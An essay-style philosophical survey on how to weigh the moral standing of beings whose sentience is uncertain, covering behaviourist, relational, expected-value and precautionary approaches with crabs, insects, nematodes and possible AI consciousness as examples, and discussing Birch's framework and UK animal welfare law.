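John Danaher's proposal, which he calls ethical behaviourism, applies more directly to animals. He argues that if a robot behaves in roughly the same way as a being that we already agree has significant moral status, we should give it the same status. His reason is that behaviour is also the evidence we rely on with other people. Nobody has ever observed another person's pain directly, and we help people who seem to be in pain without waiting for a theory of consciousness.

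Howells-Whitaker and Lazar report that Henry Shevlin has identified three claims that can't all be true. The first is that consciousness is more than a set of tendencies to behave in certain ways. The second is that only conscious beings deserve moral consideration. The third is that a being deserves moral consideration if it behaves just like another being that deserves it. Danaher keeps the third claim, at least as a rule for deciding how to act. Anyone who rejects it has to accept that a being could plead, plan and grieve exactly as we do and still not deserve moral consideration.

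This replaces the question of what a crab feels with the question of which behaviour is similar enough. A crab guards an injured limb much as a dog does, but it doesn't whimper or look to anyone for comfort. To decide whether guarding matters more than whimpering, we need some idea of what the behaviour is evidence for, and the obvious answer is suffering. Behaviour can also be imitated, as when a chatbot describes agony in great detail.

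Realists can accept Danaher's proposal as a rule about evidence. The crab's behaviour would then justify protecting it, while its suffering, if there is any, would be what made boiling it bad. Realists can't easily accept that behaviour is all that matters, because some patients who show no response at all may be conscious and in pain. Danaher claims that similar behaviour is sufficient for moral status, not that it is necessary, so his view doesn't imply that these patients lack moral status. But his rule, unlike sentientism, gives us no reason to protect them.

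### How we stand to one another

Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel reject the search for a property that gives a being moral standing. Coeckelbergh argues that we meet beings as pets, colleagues, livestock or machines, never as lists of properties, and that what we owe them comes from those relations. Gunkel draws on the philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, who thought that another being makes a claim on us before we have worked out what kind of thing it is. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar describe Gunkel as replacing the search for a property with a way of "responding to and taking responsibility for others".

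Dung lists Danaher and Gunkel among the critics who object to sentientism because we can't tell who is sentient. That objection shows at most that sentientism is hard to apply. Similarly, poison is what makes a bottle dangerous, even if we can't find out which of two bottles contains it.

The relational view avoids the problem of other minds, since we can usually see what relations a being has. But a child may see a crab as a pet while the child's uncle sees the same crab as food. If these relations determine what each person owes the crab, both are right, and the uncle has no reason to reconsider. If the uncle ought to respond to the crab as the child does, we need to know why, and the most likely reason is something about the crab, such as the possibility that it suffers. Gunkel could say that the uncle has failed to respond to another being, but the uncle would still need some way of telling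 that a crab can have a moral claim on him and a potato can't.

A realist doesn't have to be a sentientist. Relations could give beings their moral standing, and this could be true whatever anyone thinks. Realists can also accept that relations create special duties, such as those of a parent or a pet owner. A relational view is harder to combine with realism if the relation consists in how people regard the being. Crabs would then lose their moral standing if people stopped caring about them, and that indifference could never be a mistake. Some constructivists could accept this more easily than a realist could.

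Suppose a crab is starving in a lost fishing pot on the seabed, and nobody has ever seen it or ever will. If its moral standing comes only from its relations with people, it has little or none. But if the crab is suffering, anyone who believes that suffering matters morally should say that something bad is happening to it.

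## Weighing a possible sufferer by probability

Nobody can help a crab in a pot that nobody has found, but cooks and ministers decide every day what happens to other crabs. If suffering matters wherever it occurs, they need to know how much trouble to take over suffering that may not exist. The principle about risk implies that a realistic chance of causing suffering is a reason for care, but it leaves open how strong the reason is. One common proposal is to count a being's possible interests in proportion to the chance that it has any. For an act that would harm many beings of one kind, this comes to:

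expected harm = number of beings × probability of sentience × intensity and duration of the harm × moral weight

- The number is how many beings the act would affect, not how many exist.
- The probability is a credence, given the evidence, that beings of this kind can have good or bad feelings. If the act might not hurt them even if they can, we also multiply by the chance that it would.
- Intensity and duration are how bad the experience would feel and how long it would last, supposing that the beings are sentient.
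- Moral weight is how much a given amount of their suffering counts compared with the same amount of human suffering.

A being that feels nothing suffers no harm, so a 10% chance that a crab suffers an hour of agony counts as much as six minutes of certain agony.

A credence of 0.1 that a crab is sentient describes how likely it is to feel pain, not how much pain it feels. If a factory boils a thousand crabs, the expected harm equals that of boiling a hundred crabs that certainly feel it. But crabs of the same species are probably all sentient or all not, so there is a 10% chance that the factory is hurting a thousand crabs and a 90% chance that it is hurting none. Someone who most wants to avoid terrible outcomes may give crabs more weight than the expected harm suggests, and someone who wants to be fairly sure of doing some good may give them less.

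Philosophers disagree about the last factor, moral weight. Sebo's *Moral Circle Explosion* contrasts Peter Singer, who thinks equal suffering counts equally in any being, with Shelly Kagan, who doesn't. Both might rescue an elephant before a mouse. Singer's reason would be that the elephant can suffer more. Kagan would add that the elephant's suffering counts for more even when the amount is the same, because moral status varies with degrees of sentience and agency. On Singer's view, the moral weight is always 1. People often use "moral weight" more loosely, for everything that makes an animal's pain count for more or less than a person's, including how intense it is.

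### Sebo's argument

Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University, has done much to develop this approach, though he didn't invent it. Knutsson and Munthe (2017), in *A Virtue of Precaution Regarding the Moral Status of Animals*, name several earlier users, including Oscar Horta, Kai Chan and Brian Tomasik.

Sebo (2018), in *The Moral Problem of Other Minds*, compared three principles for treating beings that might be sentient. An incautionary principle permits us to treat them as though they feel nothing. A precautionary principle requires us to treat them as sentient. An expected value principle requires us to multiply the probability that they are sentient by the moral value they would have if they were. He found the last two more plausible than the first. He concluded that we ought to treat many beings as having at least partial moral status, that morality is more demanding than we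 might have thought, and that we are more clueless about what it requires.

The case against the incautionary principle is that we already take small risks of harm seriously, such as the risk that a drunk driver will hit someone or that a surgeon's patient isn't fully anaesthetised. It would be odd to count those risks but ignore a small chance that the being affected by an act can suffer at all.

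In *Moral Circle Explosion*, Sebo applies the same reasoning to moral doubt. He thinks only sentient beings matter, but he gives some weight to the view that all living things do, because he might be wrong. Harman would reject that step, but she could still accept what he says about factual doubt, which already covers a great many animals. Sebo is very unsure whether insects are sentient. Some mantids go on mating while another animal eats them, which suggests that they feel little, but flies seem to benefit from human antidepressants. He gives nematodes, tiny worms with a few hundred neurons, a low but non-zero chance of sentience. People kill trillions of insects a year on insect farms and quadrillions with insecticides.

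Sebo's book *The Moral Circle* (2025) presents the argument to a wider audience. According to a review from WellBeing International, the book opens with a puzzle in which the reader has two flatmates who look and act human. One turns out to be a Neanderthal and the other a robot with silicon chips for a brain. Sebo argues that we should extend moral concern to any being with a non-negligible chance of mattering.

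Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025) write in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* that the book stays neutral between assuming that a possible harm will happen and multiplying the harm by its probability. They object to assuming the harm because a one in a trillion chance is too small to justify doing so, and because some possible harms exclude each other. For example, a victim can't both die now and feel pain next week. Multiplying avoids both problems because each possible harm counts only in proportion to its probability.

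### One chance in a thousand

In a 2023 paper, Sebo and Robert Long argued that we should give some moral consideration to any being with at least a one in a thousand chance of being conscious, and that some AI systems will have at least that chance by 2030. They used consciousness as a stand-in for moral standing because they expected building a conscious machine to be harder than giving it good and bad feelings.

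Sebo and Long set the threshold for concern at one in a thousand to be generous to sceptics, but they would set it well below that themselves. Philosophers who would let us ignore negligible risks usually set the threshold somewhere between one in ten thousand and one in ten quadrillion.

To estimate the chance for AI systems, they listed conditions that various theories treat as necessary for consciousness, such as a body, a global workspace or living tissue. They estimated how likely each condition is to be both necessary and still missing in 2030, then multiplied together the chances that each is either unnecessary or met. If there are ten conditions, each with an even chance of being both necessary and missing, the result is 0.5 to the tenth power, or about one in a thousand, so a person that sceptical about all ten would still reach the threshold.

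Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the conditions are independent. If meeting one condition makes the others more likely to be met, the true probability is higher than the product, and if it makes them less likely, the true probability is lower. A sceptic can also put the probability below 0.1% by being more than 99.9% sure of a single obstacle, such as that consciousness requires living tissue. Experts disagree so widely about consciousness that this much confidence seems hard to justify.

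The conclusion is also modest, because a being with a one in a thousand chance of being able to suffer gets only some consideration. On the expected value approach, its interests may count for a thousandth of what they otherwise would. *When Should We Protect AI?* (Mikeda, 2026) adopts the threshold and adds protections that grow with the evidence. Under this scheme, basic language models trigger only light duties, such as documenting design decisions and researching welfare.

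How we apply a threshold can matter more than where we set it. Sebo and Long imagine a being with a one in forty chance of mattering, and an act with a one in forty chance of harming it if it does matter. The combined chance is one in 1,600, so someone with their threshold might ignore it. Now suppose the act affects a million such beings, all of one kind, so that either all of them matter or none do, and it has the same chance of harming each. The act then has a one in forty chance of harming about 25,000 beings that matter, though the risk to each is still below the threshold. Anyone who uses a threshold should therefore apply it to the whole outcome and not to each victim separately.

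### Ten cattle or ten million insects

Wild Animal Initiative's *Handling uncertainty about moral patienthood* (2019) suggests that even someone only 10% confident that insects are sentient may find their welfare worth working on, because there are so many of them. This matters, for example, when farming switches from larger animals to insects. Suppose a food company could get the same protein from ten cattle or ten million insects. The figures here are invented, and one unit is the harm that farming does to one of the cattle.

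| Factor | Ten cattle | Ten million insects |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 10 | 10,000,000 |
| Probability of sentience | 1 | 0.1 |
| Intensity and duration for each | 1 | 0.01 |
| Moral weight, relative to cattle | 1 | 0.1 |
| Expected harm | 10 | 1,000 |

The insects are probably not sentient, and if they are, each insect's suffering is far milder than a cow's and counts for less. The expected harm to the insects is still a hundred times greater. The two options would be equally bad only if the credence in insect sentience were 0.001.

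Small groups of insects don't have this effect. Shriver, in *The Role of Neuroscience in Precise, Precautionary, and Probabilistic Accounts of Sentience*, imagines a fire in which someone can save ten cows, fifteen chickens, fifty fish or seventy ants. By the figures in the table, the seventy ants together count for less than a hundredth of a cow, and it would take 100,000 ants to equal the ten cows.

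Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong put the number of insects in the world at about 10¹⁹. If each has a 10% chance of having a millionth of a human's sentience, the expected total is 10¹⁹ × 0.1 × 0.000001, or the equivalent of a trillion people. There are about eight billion people, so insect interests would outweigh ours by more than a hundred to one.

### Whether this asks too much

Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong imagine a citizens' panel that represents each species in proportion to these sums, with about a hundred members speaking for insects for every one speaking for humans. They ask why such a panel wouldn't decide to raze London, given how many insects and other animals die there each year.

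Sebo accepts that insects could take priority over humans in principle. But he points out that we know little about how to help them, that people who neglect themselves can't help anyone for long, and that the fate of humanity will probably determine how well other beings live in the distant future. He favours policies that benefit humans and animals together, such as ending factory farming. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong suspect this is too comfortable. If the interests of insects and fish vastly outweigh ours, they write, asking people to put themselves first slightly less often is like advising a slave owner to beat his slaves slightly less. They leave open whether we should accept the radical conclusion or reject the principles that lead to it.

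The comparison is fair if morality requires us always to do the most good. But a large expected harm gives us a strong reason to act, not a decisive one, and most people don't think they must give up nearly everything whenever others would gain more. They already need such a limit for human strangers, who are clearly sentient and whom their money could help. The limit more easily justifies refusing to devote our lives to insects than it justifies harming them. For example, a cook may have a duty not to boil crabs even if she has no duty to rescue them from the sea.

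The formula also assumes that small harms add up. Many people doubt that any number of mild headaches could be worse than one person's death by torture, and they might say the same about the faint pains of insects. If they are right, we can't simply multiply by the number of beings. Whether small harms add up is a question about pure moral truths, so no discovery about insects would answer it.

Sebo considers a still more radical combination of views, on which insects are moral patients, all moral patients have an equal stake in life, welfare adds up across individuals, and equal interests count equally in any species. If all four are true, we should save two ants from a runaway trolley rather than one human stranger. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that each view could be worth taking seriously even if the combination is not. If each view had an even chance of being true and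 they were independent, the combination would have a one in sixteen chance. If ants count for nothing unless all four views are true, two ants would then count for an eighth of a person, so we should save the stranger. But ten million ants would count for 625,000 people, so we should save a colony of that size instead.

### Tiny chances and enormous numbers

The same reasoning extends to beings that almost nobody thinks are sentient. Sebo (2023), in *The Rebugnant Conclusion*, calls this "Pascal's bugging", after Eliezer Yudkowsky's puzzle "Pascal's mugging". In that puzzle, a mugger asks for $10 and promises to return $20 tomorrow. You should refuse if you think the chance of repayment is below a half. But the mugger keeps raising the offer, and if the promised sum grows faster than your trust shrinks, the expected repayment eventually exceeds $10. Handing over the money seems absurd, but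 ordinary expected value theory requires it.

Microbes and tiny worms could play the same role as the mugger's promises in Pascal's mugging. Suppose there are 10²⁰ nematodes, with a one in a million chance of being sentient, and that each would count for a millionth of a person if they were. Weighted by that probability, they would together count for as much as a hundred million people. We might then have to put the interests of nematodes before those of everyone in a large country.

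Sebo thinks utilitarians should accept such conclusions in theory. He expects our intuitions to mislead us about beings so unlike ourselves, and he thinks it would be rash to give microbes no chance at all of being able to suffer. In practice, he says, we may know so little about what is good for them that we can set them aside. That works if we know nothing about how our acts affect them. If we know a little, our uncertainty only adds another small factor to the multiplication, and the population may be large enough to outweigh it.

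A threshold would stop the smallest chances from dominating, but any exact line seems arbitrary. If the threshold were one in a thousand, a risk of 1.01 in a thousand would count in full while a risk of 0.99 in a thousand wouldn't count at all. People could also divide a risk into more specific ones that each fall below the threshold. A one in a hundred chance that nematodes suffer might consist of twenty specific possibilities, each with a chance of one in two thousand. Someone who ignored each of them would ignore the whole risk. A defender of thresholds therefore needs a principled way of grouping possibilities, and there is no agreed way to do this.

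None of this gives the cook a reason to ignore crabs. We can refuse to organize our lives around a one in a quintillion chance and still take seriously a chance of one in ten, or even one in a hundred, since people ordinarily insure against risks of that size.

### Where the numbers come from

The calculation about nematodes is also very sensitive to its inputs. If the chance of sentience and the weight of each worm are each one in a billion instead of one in a million, 10²⁰ nematodes count for only a hundred people. Nobody knows how to tell one in a million from one in a billion here, so the result is little more than a guess.

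Wild Animal Initiative concedes that an expected value is only as useful as the estimates behind it. If the probability, the intensity and the moral weight could each be wrong by a factor of a hundred, their product could be wrong by a factor of a million. In *Précis of The Edge of Sentience*, Birch (2025) prefers to judge precautions by whether they are proportionate.

But people who refuse to use numbers are still making a judgment. A company that switches to insects without considering whether they can suffer is acting as though the expected harm to them were small. Writing the factors down at least lets other people see which one they disagree with.

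Sometimes a decision also stays the same when the estimates change a lot, as the choice of stunning did over a wide range of credences in the minister's table. With the cattle and the insects, any credence from 0.01 to 0.8 gives an expected harm to the insects of between 100 and 8,000, always more than the cattle's 10. But if the intensity and the moral weight were each a hundred times lower, the insects' total at the original credence would fall to 0.1, and the company should farm the insects. Research on how intensely insects could feel might then be worth more than another study of whether they feel at all.

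Multiplying by the probability of sentience helps least when we don't know whether an effect is good or bad. Sebo notes that a warmer climate may produce more small animals and fewer large ones. That would be good if the small animals' lives are pleasant on balance and bad if they are mostly miserable. A low probability of sentience reduces the weight of the possible good and the possible harm equally, so it doesn't help us tell which is right. Boiling a crab alive is a much easier case because it would clearly be bad for the crab if the crab is sentient.

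### The two-envelopes problem

People who agree on every probability can still get opposite answers if they choose different units. Suppose a crab's pain is equally likely to have 0.01 or 1 times the moral weight of a person's, where "moral weight" loosely includes the pain's intensity.

| Unit | Pain of | If a crab counts 0.01 | If a crab counts 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human pain = 1 | Person | 1 | 1 | 1 |
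| Human pain = 1 | Crab | 0.01 | 1 | 0.505 |
| Crab pain = 1 | Person | 100 | 1 | 50.5 |
| Crab pain = 1 | Crab | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In human units, the crab's pain is worth 0.505 of the person's. In crab units, the person's pain is worth 50.5 times the crab's, so the crab's is worth 1/50.5, or about 0.02, of the person's. The first value for the crab's pain is about 25 times the second.

The choice of unit can reverse a decision. Suppose we can spare either one person or ten crabs an hour of pain. In human units the crabs' pain comes to 5.05 and the person's to 1, so we should help the crabs. In crab units the crabs' pain comes to 10 and the person's to 50.5, so we should help the person.

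The problem is named after an old puzzle in which one of two envelopes contains twice as much money as the other, and you pick one at random. The other envelope seems equally likely to hold double your amount or half of it, which averages 1.25 times what you have, so you should apparently swap. But by the same reasoning, you should then swap back. The mistake is to treat "your amount" as the same sum in both possibilities. Similarly, averaging in human units treats a person's pain as equally bad in both possibilities, and averaging in crab units treats the crab's pain that way.

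If there is a common scale, we can check which assumption is right. Suppose we know that the person's pain has a badness of 10, and that the crab's is equally likely to have a badness of 0.1 or 10. The crab's average is 5.05, so its pain is worth 0.505 of the person's. Suppose instead that we know the crab's pain has a badness of 1, and that the person's is equally likely to be 100 or 1. The person's average is 50.5, so the crab's pain is worth about 0.02 of the person's. In general, we should average the badness of each being's pain on the common scale *before* comparing them.

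### What a realist can add

A realist can hold that such a scale exists. If badness is a felt quality, as Rawlette thinks, then a pain's badness is a fact about the pain, whatever units anyone uses. We may be very unsure of the amounts, but the question of how to average them would still have an answer.

Other realists can't rely on this so easily. Suppose we are unsure whether Singer's view or Kagan's is right, but we know that the crab's pain is exactly as intense as the person's. If Kagan is right, does the crab's pain matter less than Singer thinks, or does the person's matter more? The diner faced the same difficulty over chicken. In their book, MacAskill and colleagues favour a universal scale of value that rival moral theories share, which would answer the question if such a scale exists. But a realist might think that morality contains only facts about how much one thing matters *compared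 with* another, and would then have no more of a common scale than anyone else.

An anti-realist such as Tomasik sees moral weight as partly a decision about how much to care. The two possibilities are then something like two people he might become, one of whom cares a hundred times less about crabs relative to humans. There may be no fact about whether that person cares less about crabs or more about humans. He can settle what he should do by deciding to hold his concern for humans fixed, but he can't say that someone who held their concern for crabs fixed is wrong about the value of pain.

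Some proposals avoid assuming a fact of this kind. Michael St. Jules argued in 2024 that we should use human units because we understand the value of suffering through our own experience of it. An anti-realist can accept this because it starts from what we already care about. A realist can accept it too, as a claim about evidence, because we know how bad our own pain is and are guessing about the crab's. A crab that could reason would know its own pain best and use crab units, so it would calculate a much greater weight for humans than we would give ourselves. The realist can accept that both we and the crab are reasonable because we have different evidence. If we had the same evidence and merely preferred different units, the realist would have to say that at least one of us was mistaken.

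The geometric mean, the square root of 0.01 × 1, gives the crab a weight of 0.1 in either unit. Realists and anti-realists can both use it, but it is hard to say why they should, except that it gives a consistent answer. It also fails if there is any chance that the weight is zero, because the mean is then zero however likely the other possibilities are.

We could also stop looking for an exchange rate and instead spend part of a budget according to each view, as the funder Open Philanthropy has described doing with its grants. Someone still has to choose the size of each part, and a single decision, such as whether to ban a trade, can't be divided this way.

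The cook doesn't need to know exactly how to weigh a crab's suffering against a person's. With a credence of 0.1 and the lower weight of 0.02, three minutes of agony for a crab count as much as about a third of a second of it for a person, or about nine seconds with the higher weight. Most people would take a few moments' trouble to spare someone even a third of a second in boiling water. But for a minister comparing the suffering of millions of crabs with the loss of people's jobs, the choice of unit could decide whether the crab trade survives.

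## Precautionary rules and proportionate protection

A minister deciding what to do about crabs may never have a defensible probability that they feel pain, or an agreed figure for how much their pain counts. Many people who write about animal welfare think ministers can act without either, by setting a standard of evidence in advance and protecting any animal that meets it.

Shriver, who imagined the fire with the cows and the ants, distinguishes this precautionary approach from two others. The precise approach is to try to determine exactly which animals are sentient. The probabilistic approach is to estimate how likely each animal is to be sentient and weigh its interests accordingly, as Sebo does.

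The precautionary and probabilistic approaches can give different advice on the same evidence. If we weigh by probability, enough nematodes can outweigh almost anything, however weak the evidence that a nematode feels. A precautionary rule protects a species once the evidence that it can suffer meets a fixed standard. Nematodes get no protection while the evidence falls short, and crabs that have met the standard get some protection whether the chance that they suffer is 0.2 or 0.7. Officials can apply such a rule without relying on calculations that people distrust. But a single experiment can move a species from no protection to some, even if it hardly changes how likely that species is to suffer.

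### A bar for evidence and a duty to act

Precautionary principles come from environmental policy. In 1992 the United Nations declared that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against it. Birch (2017), in *Animal sentience and the precautionary principle*, adapted this principle to animal welfare. In his version, doubt about whether animals are sentient is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures to protect them from serious threats to their welfare.

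That is still too vague to settle whether the law should protect crabs, so Birch adds two rules:

1. For the purposes of animal protection law, there is enough evidence that an order of animals is sentient if experiments of normal scientific quality find at least one credible indicator of sentience in at least one of its species.
2. Lawmakers should aim to bring every such order within the scope of animal protection law.

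The decapod order has about 15,000 species, and scientists have looked for sentience in only a handful. Robert Elwood and Mirjam Appel gave hermit crabs electric shocks inside their shells, and found that the crabs traded off the strength of the shock against the quality of the shell. Under Birch's first rule, this finding is enough to count every decapod as sentient for legal purposes. Birch lowers the standard of evidence for inferring sentience from behaviour and for generalising from one species to the whole order, but not for the experiment itself, which still needs a decent sample and proper statistics.

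Under the second rule, once the evidence is sufficient, Birch wants ministers to ask only how to prevent the harm most cheaply. They would not ask, as they usually do, whether it is worth preventing given the government's other aims. His reason is that science and lawmaking are both slow. In 2005 a European panel recommended protecting decapods in laboratories, largely because morphine seemed to dull crabs' defensive responses. A 2008 draft law included them, but biomedical researchers objected, and the final version of 2010 protected octopuses but not crabs. A later study failed to find the morphine effect in another species of crab. By then Elwood and Appel had published better evidence of a different kind, but legislators didn't change the law in response to either finding.

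Researchers had also warned that protecting crabs could backfire. If experiments on crabs involve less paperwork than experiments on fish, scientists have a reason to use crabs instead, which may be an improvement if fish have richer feelings. Protecting crabs could remove that reason. Birch thinks this is the objection to take most seriously. He proposes protecting both but keeping the procedures lighter for crabs. His second rule allows this because it only brings an animal within the scope of the law, and lawmakers still have to decide how much protection the animal gets.

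### How low to set the bar

A stronger rule would remove the bar. Jones (2017), in *The precautionary principle*, considers treating every member of a species as sentient if there is any uncertainty about the species. Since there is some uncertainty about everything alive, we would have to treat every living thing as sentient, and Jones rejects the rule as impractical and far too demanding. He is just as critical of the opposite rule, which he calls "decautionary", under which we would treat a species as feeling nothing until someone rigorously proves otherwise. He thinks scientists followed this rule for most of their history. Jones adds that science can't justify putting the burden of proof nearer to one extreme than the other, which, if he is right, makes the choice of a bar partly a moral one.

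Simon Leadbeater suggested presuming that all animals, though not all living things, are sentient, and demanding strong evidence from anyone who wants to exclude a species. In *Refining the precautionary framework*, Birch (2017) replied that nobody has a clear standard for evidence that an animal feels nothing. If failing to find any indicators of sentience is enough, Leadbeater's proposal is close to Birch's own, and if it isn't, sponges stay protected whatever anyone discovers. This is a good reply, but it doesn't help animals that nobody has tested. Birch partly addressed this problem by amending his rules so that the law can also cover orders closely related to one that meets the standard of evidence.

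Other critics wanted to require at least two indicators. Birch answered that his indicators are demanding, since merely having nociceptors doesn't count as one. But he accepted that a single finding may sometimes call for urgent research rather than immediate protection.

The 2021 review of crabs and octopuses set a stricter threshold of five of its eight criteria. Fischer, Gottlieb and colleagues defend that number in *Defending and refining the Birch et al. (2021) precautionary framework* (2025) by comparing it with the evidence for birds when they gained legal protection. In 1970 the United States extended its Animal Welfare Act to birds, apart from those in farming and research. Based on the studies available in 1969, birds would have met only three of the eight criteria with high confidence. If it was right to protect birds then, a threshold of five can hardly be too low. Adult flies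 and cockroaches now meet six of the criteria.

Someone could object that people in 1970 had better reasons than published experiments for thinking that birds feel. Fischer and colleagues answer that many scientists then still thought of animals as automata and believed that consciousness needs a neocortex or language. That weakens the objection, but we approve of the decision partly because later research supported it. To use the decision as a precedent, we have to judge that it would have been right even if birds had turned out to feel nothing.

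Beings that almost certainly feel nothing can also meet some of the criteria. Rats still protect their wounds after scientists have removed their upper brains, and unconscious people still have nociceptors. Fischer and colleagues suggest refining the criteria to reduce such false positives. They expect the refinements to change which precautions are justified for an animal more often than whether any precautions are justified.

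### Candidates and priorities

In *The Edge of Sentience*, Birch (2024) extends the approach to unresponsive patients, fetuses, organoids and AI systems. He replaces the question "Is it sentient?" with "Is it a sentience candidate?" A being is a sentience candidate if the evidence implies a realistic possibility of sentience that policymakers would be irresponsible to ignore, and is detailed enough for people to identify risks to the being's welfare and design precautions.

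Birch judges whether sentience is a realistic possibility by asking if the being could be sentient according to some theory with serious evidence behind it. Being unable to rule sentience out isn't enough, because at present nobody can rule it out for anything. The theories with serious evidence give a central role to the forebrain, the midbrain or something that does a similar job. A patient whose whole brain has died therefore doesn't meet this test, even if we can imagine that the spinal cord feels something. Birch deliberately gives no figure for a realistic possibility. British officials use a scale on which the phrase means a probability of at least 40%, which he thinks is much too high.

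People who disagree about consciousness can still agree on this. Birch argued in 2022 that some materialists must think there is no fact about whether hens are conscious. Even a materialist who thinks so can use the list of candidates until a better concept replaces sentience.

A being may still be an investigation priority when the evidence is too weak to make it a sentience candidate. This means that further research could plausibly make it one, and that human activity affects it in ways that would then call for precautions. Birch offers the following measures as proposals for public debate.

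| Being | How Birch classes it | Some of the measures he proposes |
|---|---|---|
| Unresponsive patient with sleep-wake cycles | Assume sentient | Pain relief for any sign that would mean pain in a conscious patient |
| Fetus from the start of the second trimester | Candidate | Consider pain relief during surgery to treat it |
| Octopuses, crabs and lobsters | Candidates | No octopus farms, and no boiling alive without stunning |
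| Adult insects | Candidates | Licences and a welfare code for farms |
| Insect larvae, spiders, snails, nematodes and some prawns | Investigation priorities | More research, and licences for any farms |
| Organoid with a working brainstem | Candidate | Ethical review, and perhaps a ban on making that type |

The second condition has the awkward consequence that if two species are equally likely to suffer but scientists have studied only one, only that one can be a candidate. Birch defends this by arguing that we can't design good precautions for an animal we know almost nothing about, so we should study it urgently instead of guessing. But this would give a company farming an obscure species a reason to prefer that nobody studies it. His licensing scheme would partly address this problem, because the company would have to sign up to a welfare code and, where necessary, pay for the research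 behind it.

*The Edge of Sentience* also warns against equating sentience with pain, since an animal might have other good and bad feelings. Lane and Clayton (2026), in *Dimensional welfare beyond pain*, argue that the law should take this further by using the pain-centred criteria to establish that an animal's welfare is at stake, then mapping other dimensions of its experience to find out what it needs. For example, if a crab can be distressed without being in pain, stunning it before slaughter does not address any distress it felt during days in a crowded tank.

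### Deciding what is proportionate

Almost any measure can count as erring on the side of caution, from a leaflet for cooks to a ban on fishing. Birch therefore proposes four tests for whether a precaution is proportionate, called the PARC tests after their initials. Suppose a minister is considering whether to require kitchens to stun crabs.

1. *Permissibility in principle.* Could the measure ever be acceptable? This rules out anything that violates an absolute human right, such as freedom from torture, or that departs too far from a society's shared values. A stunning rule plainly passes.
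2. *Adequacy.* Does the measure reduce the risk to an acceptable level or, if nothing can, by as much as any permissible measure would?
3. *Reasonable necessity.* Does it impose costs beyond what adequacy requires? If stunning is adequate, closing down the crab trade goes too far.
4. *Consistency.* Does it fit with how we treat similar risks, and could it create a new danger as serious as the old one? If no one may boil a chicken alive, there has to be some evidence about crabs that justifies treating them differently. A ban on crab might also lead diners to eat a great many more prawns.

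The second test depends mostly on the word "acceptable". Closing the trade would always be an adequate measure, because it would remove the risk of hurting crabs in kitchens. Whether a less drastic measure is also adequate depends on how much risk of suffering people will accept for the sake of crab dinners and fishing jobs. Birch says in *Overconfidence about sentience is everywhere*, an essay for Oxford University Press, that proportionality doesn't reduce to calculating costs and benefits, because people disagree too deeply about values to measure both on one scale. He is right about how people deliberate, but any level of risk they accept still implies a trade-off between costs and benefits.

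Birch wants ordinary citizens to make that judgment. A polling company would select a panel representative of the population, ideally with at least 150 members. Scientists would tell the panel how likely each measure is to reduce the risk and how confident they are, but would not say which measures they favor. Birch took part in similar public dialogues on genome editing in 2021 and 2022. The citizens accepted what the experts said about the science but disagreed with them about values. They worried, for example, that breeding disease-resistant animals would entrench intensive farming.

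Birch fears that otherwise experts will impose their own values without acknowledging it. When British scientists advised the government to close schools in March 2020, they were implicitly judging that the harm to children was worth the protection for people at risk from COVID-19. Birch says this wasn't for them to decide, though he doesn't say they judged wrongly. He doesn't want ethicists to decide either, because he denies that they have any special insight into how much weight each value should get.

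Moral realists can accept this without thinking that the panel's answer is true because the panel gave it. Most people in many past societies would have voted to keep slavery. A fair procedure gives a government the right to act on the result, but the result may still be badly mistaken about what we owe crabs. Because crabs can't sit on the panel, Birch would have animal welfare experts or organisations speak for them. He would also have the decision reviewed periodically and whenever important new evidence appears.

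British law partly follows this approach for crabs, lobsters and octopuses. The Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022, which the 2021 review influenced, recognises all vertebrates, decapods and cephalopods as sentient, including the prawns that Birch classes only as investigation priorities. But the Act places duties on the government, not on cooks. It created a committee that can report on whether ministers have properly considered how a policy might harm animals, and the responsible minister must reply to Parliament within three months. The Animal Welfare Act 2006, which makes it a crime to cause unnecessary suffering, defines an animal as a vertebrate, though ministers can add invertebrates. The promised guidance against live boiling does not change that definition. By Birch's consistency test, ministers should explain to the public why one Act recognises crabs as sentient and the other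 leaves them out.

### Which mistake is worse

We can make two kinds of mistake when we don't know whether a being is sentient. Under-attribution is treating a sentient being as non-sentient, and over-attribution is treating a non-sentient being as sentient. Precautionary rules accept more over-attribution to avoid under-attribution.

Birch supports this with cases in which experts were too sure that someone felt nothing. An illness left Kate Bainbridge unresponsive for about five months when she was 26. Her doctors presumed she was unconscious, so nobody explained her feeding tube to her. She later described trying to hold her breath to escape the pain when staff suctioned her mouth. Birch also reports that until the 1980s surgeons routinely operated on newborn babies without anaesthetic, partly because they doubted babies felt pain. A surgeon who qualified in 1966 replied under the essay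 that this was true only of circumcision. Researchers found that the babies had massive stress responses that did lasting damage, so anaesthesia was safer as well as kinder.

These cases show that under-attribution can be terrible, but caution had few drawbacks in either of them. Żuradzki, in *The varieties of precaution* (2026), asks for a justification of the priority that takes more account of the kind of case. Over-attributing sentience to crabs mainly wastes the price of a stunner, while over-attributing it to fetuses may burden pregnant women. Birch does treat the two differently in *The Edge of Sentience*. He separates fetal sentience from the question of whether abortion is permissible, which he thinks depends mainly on personhood and bodily autonomy, and he gives women's voices particular weight in setting rules on pain relief. Żuradzki also asks for a fuller explanation of how one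 framework produces such different recommendations.

Żuradzki also wants Birch to distinguish between kinds of risk aversion, because they can support different policies. Suppose a government can afford either stunners for crabs or better slaughterhouses for pigs. Someone who most fears the worst outcome may choose the stunners, since that outcome might be vast numbers of crabs dying in agony. Someone who most fears wasting the money, or who dislikes relying on probabilities that nobody knows, will choose the pigs, because pigs almost certainly feel. All three attitudes are cautious, so telling the government to err on the side of caution doesn't help it choose.

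Protection could start at a threshold of evidence or increase steadily as the evidence grows stronger. *How precaution should track uncertainty in animal sentience judgements* (Carranza Pinedo, 2026) examines this relation between precaution and uncertainty. Birch's framework combines the two approaches. Meeting the threshold only requires a society to discuss precautions. A panel should then take weak evidence into account, and may decide to do nothing. *Sentience and the science-policy nexus* (Birch, 2025) describes the line between the sentient and the non-sentient as a pragmatic one that decisions force us to draw. A realist about consciousness can accept such a line while thinking that the real boundary lies elsewhere.

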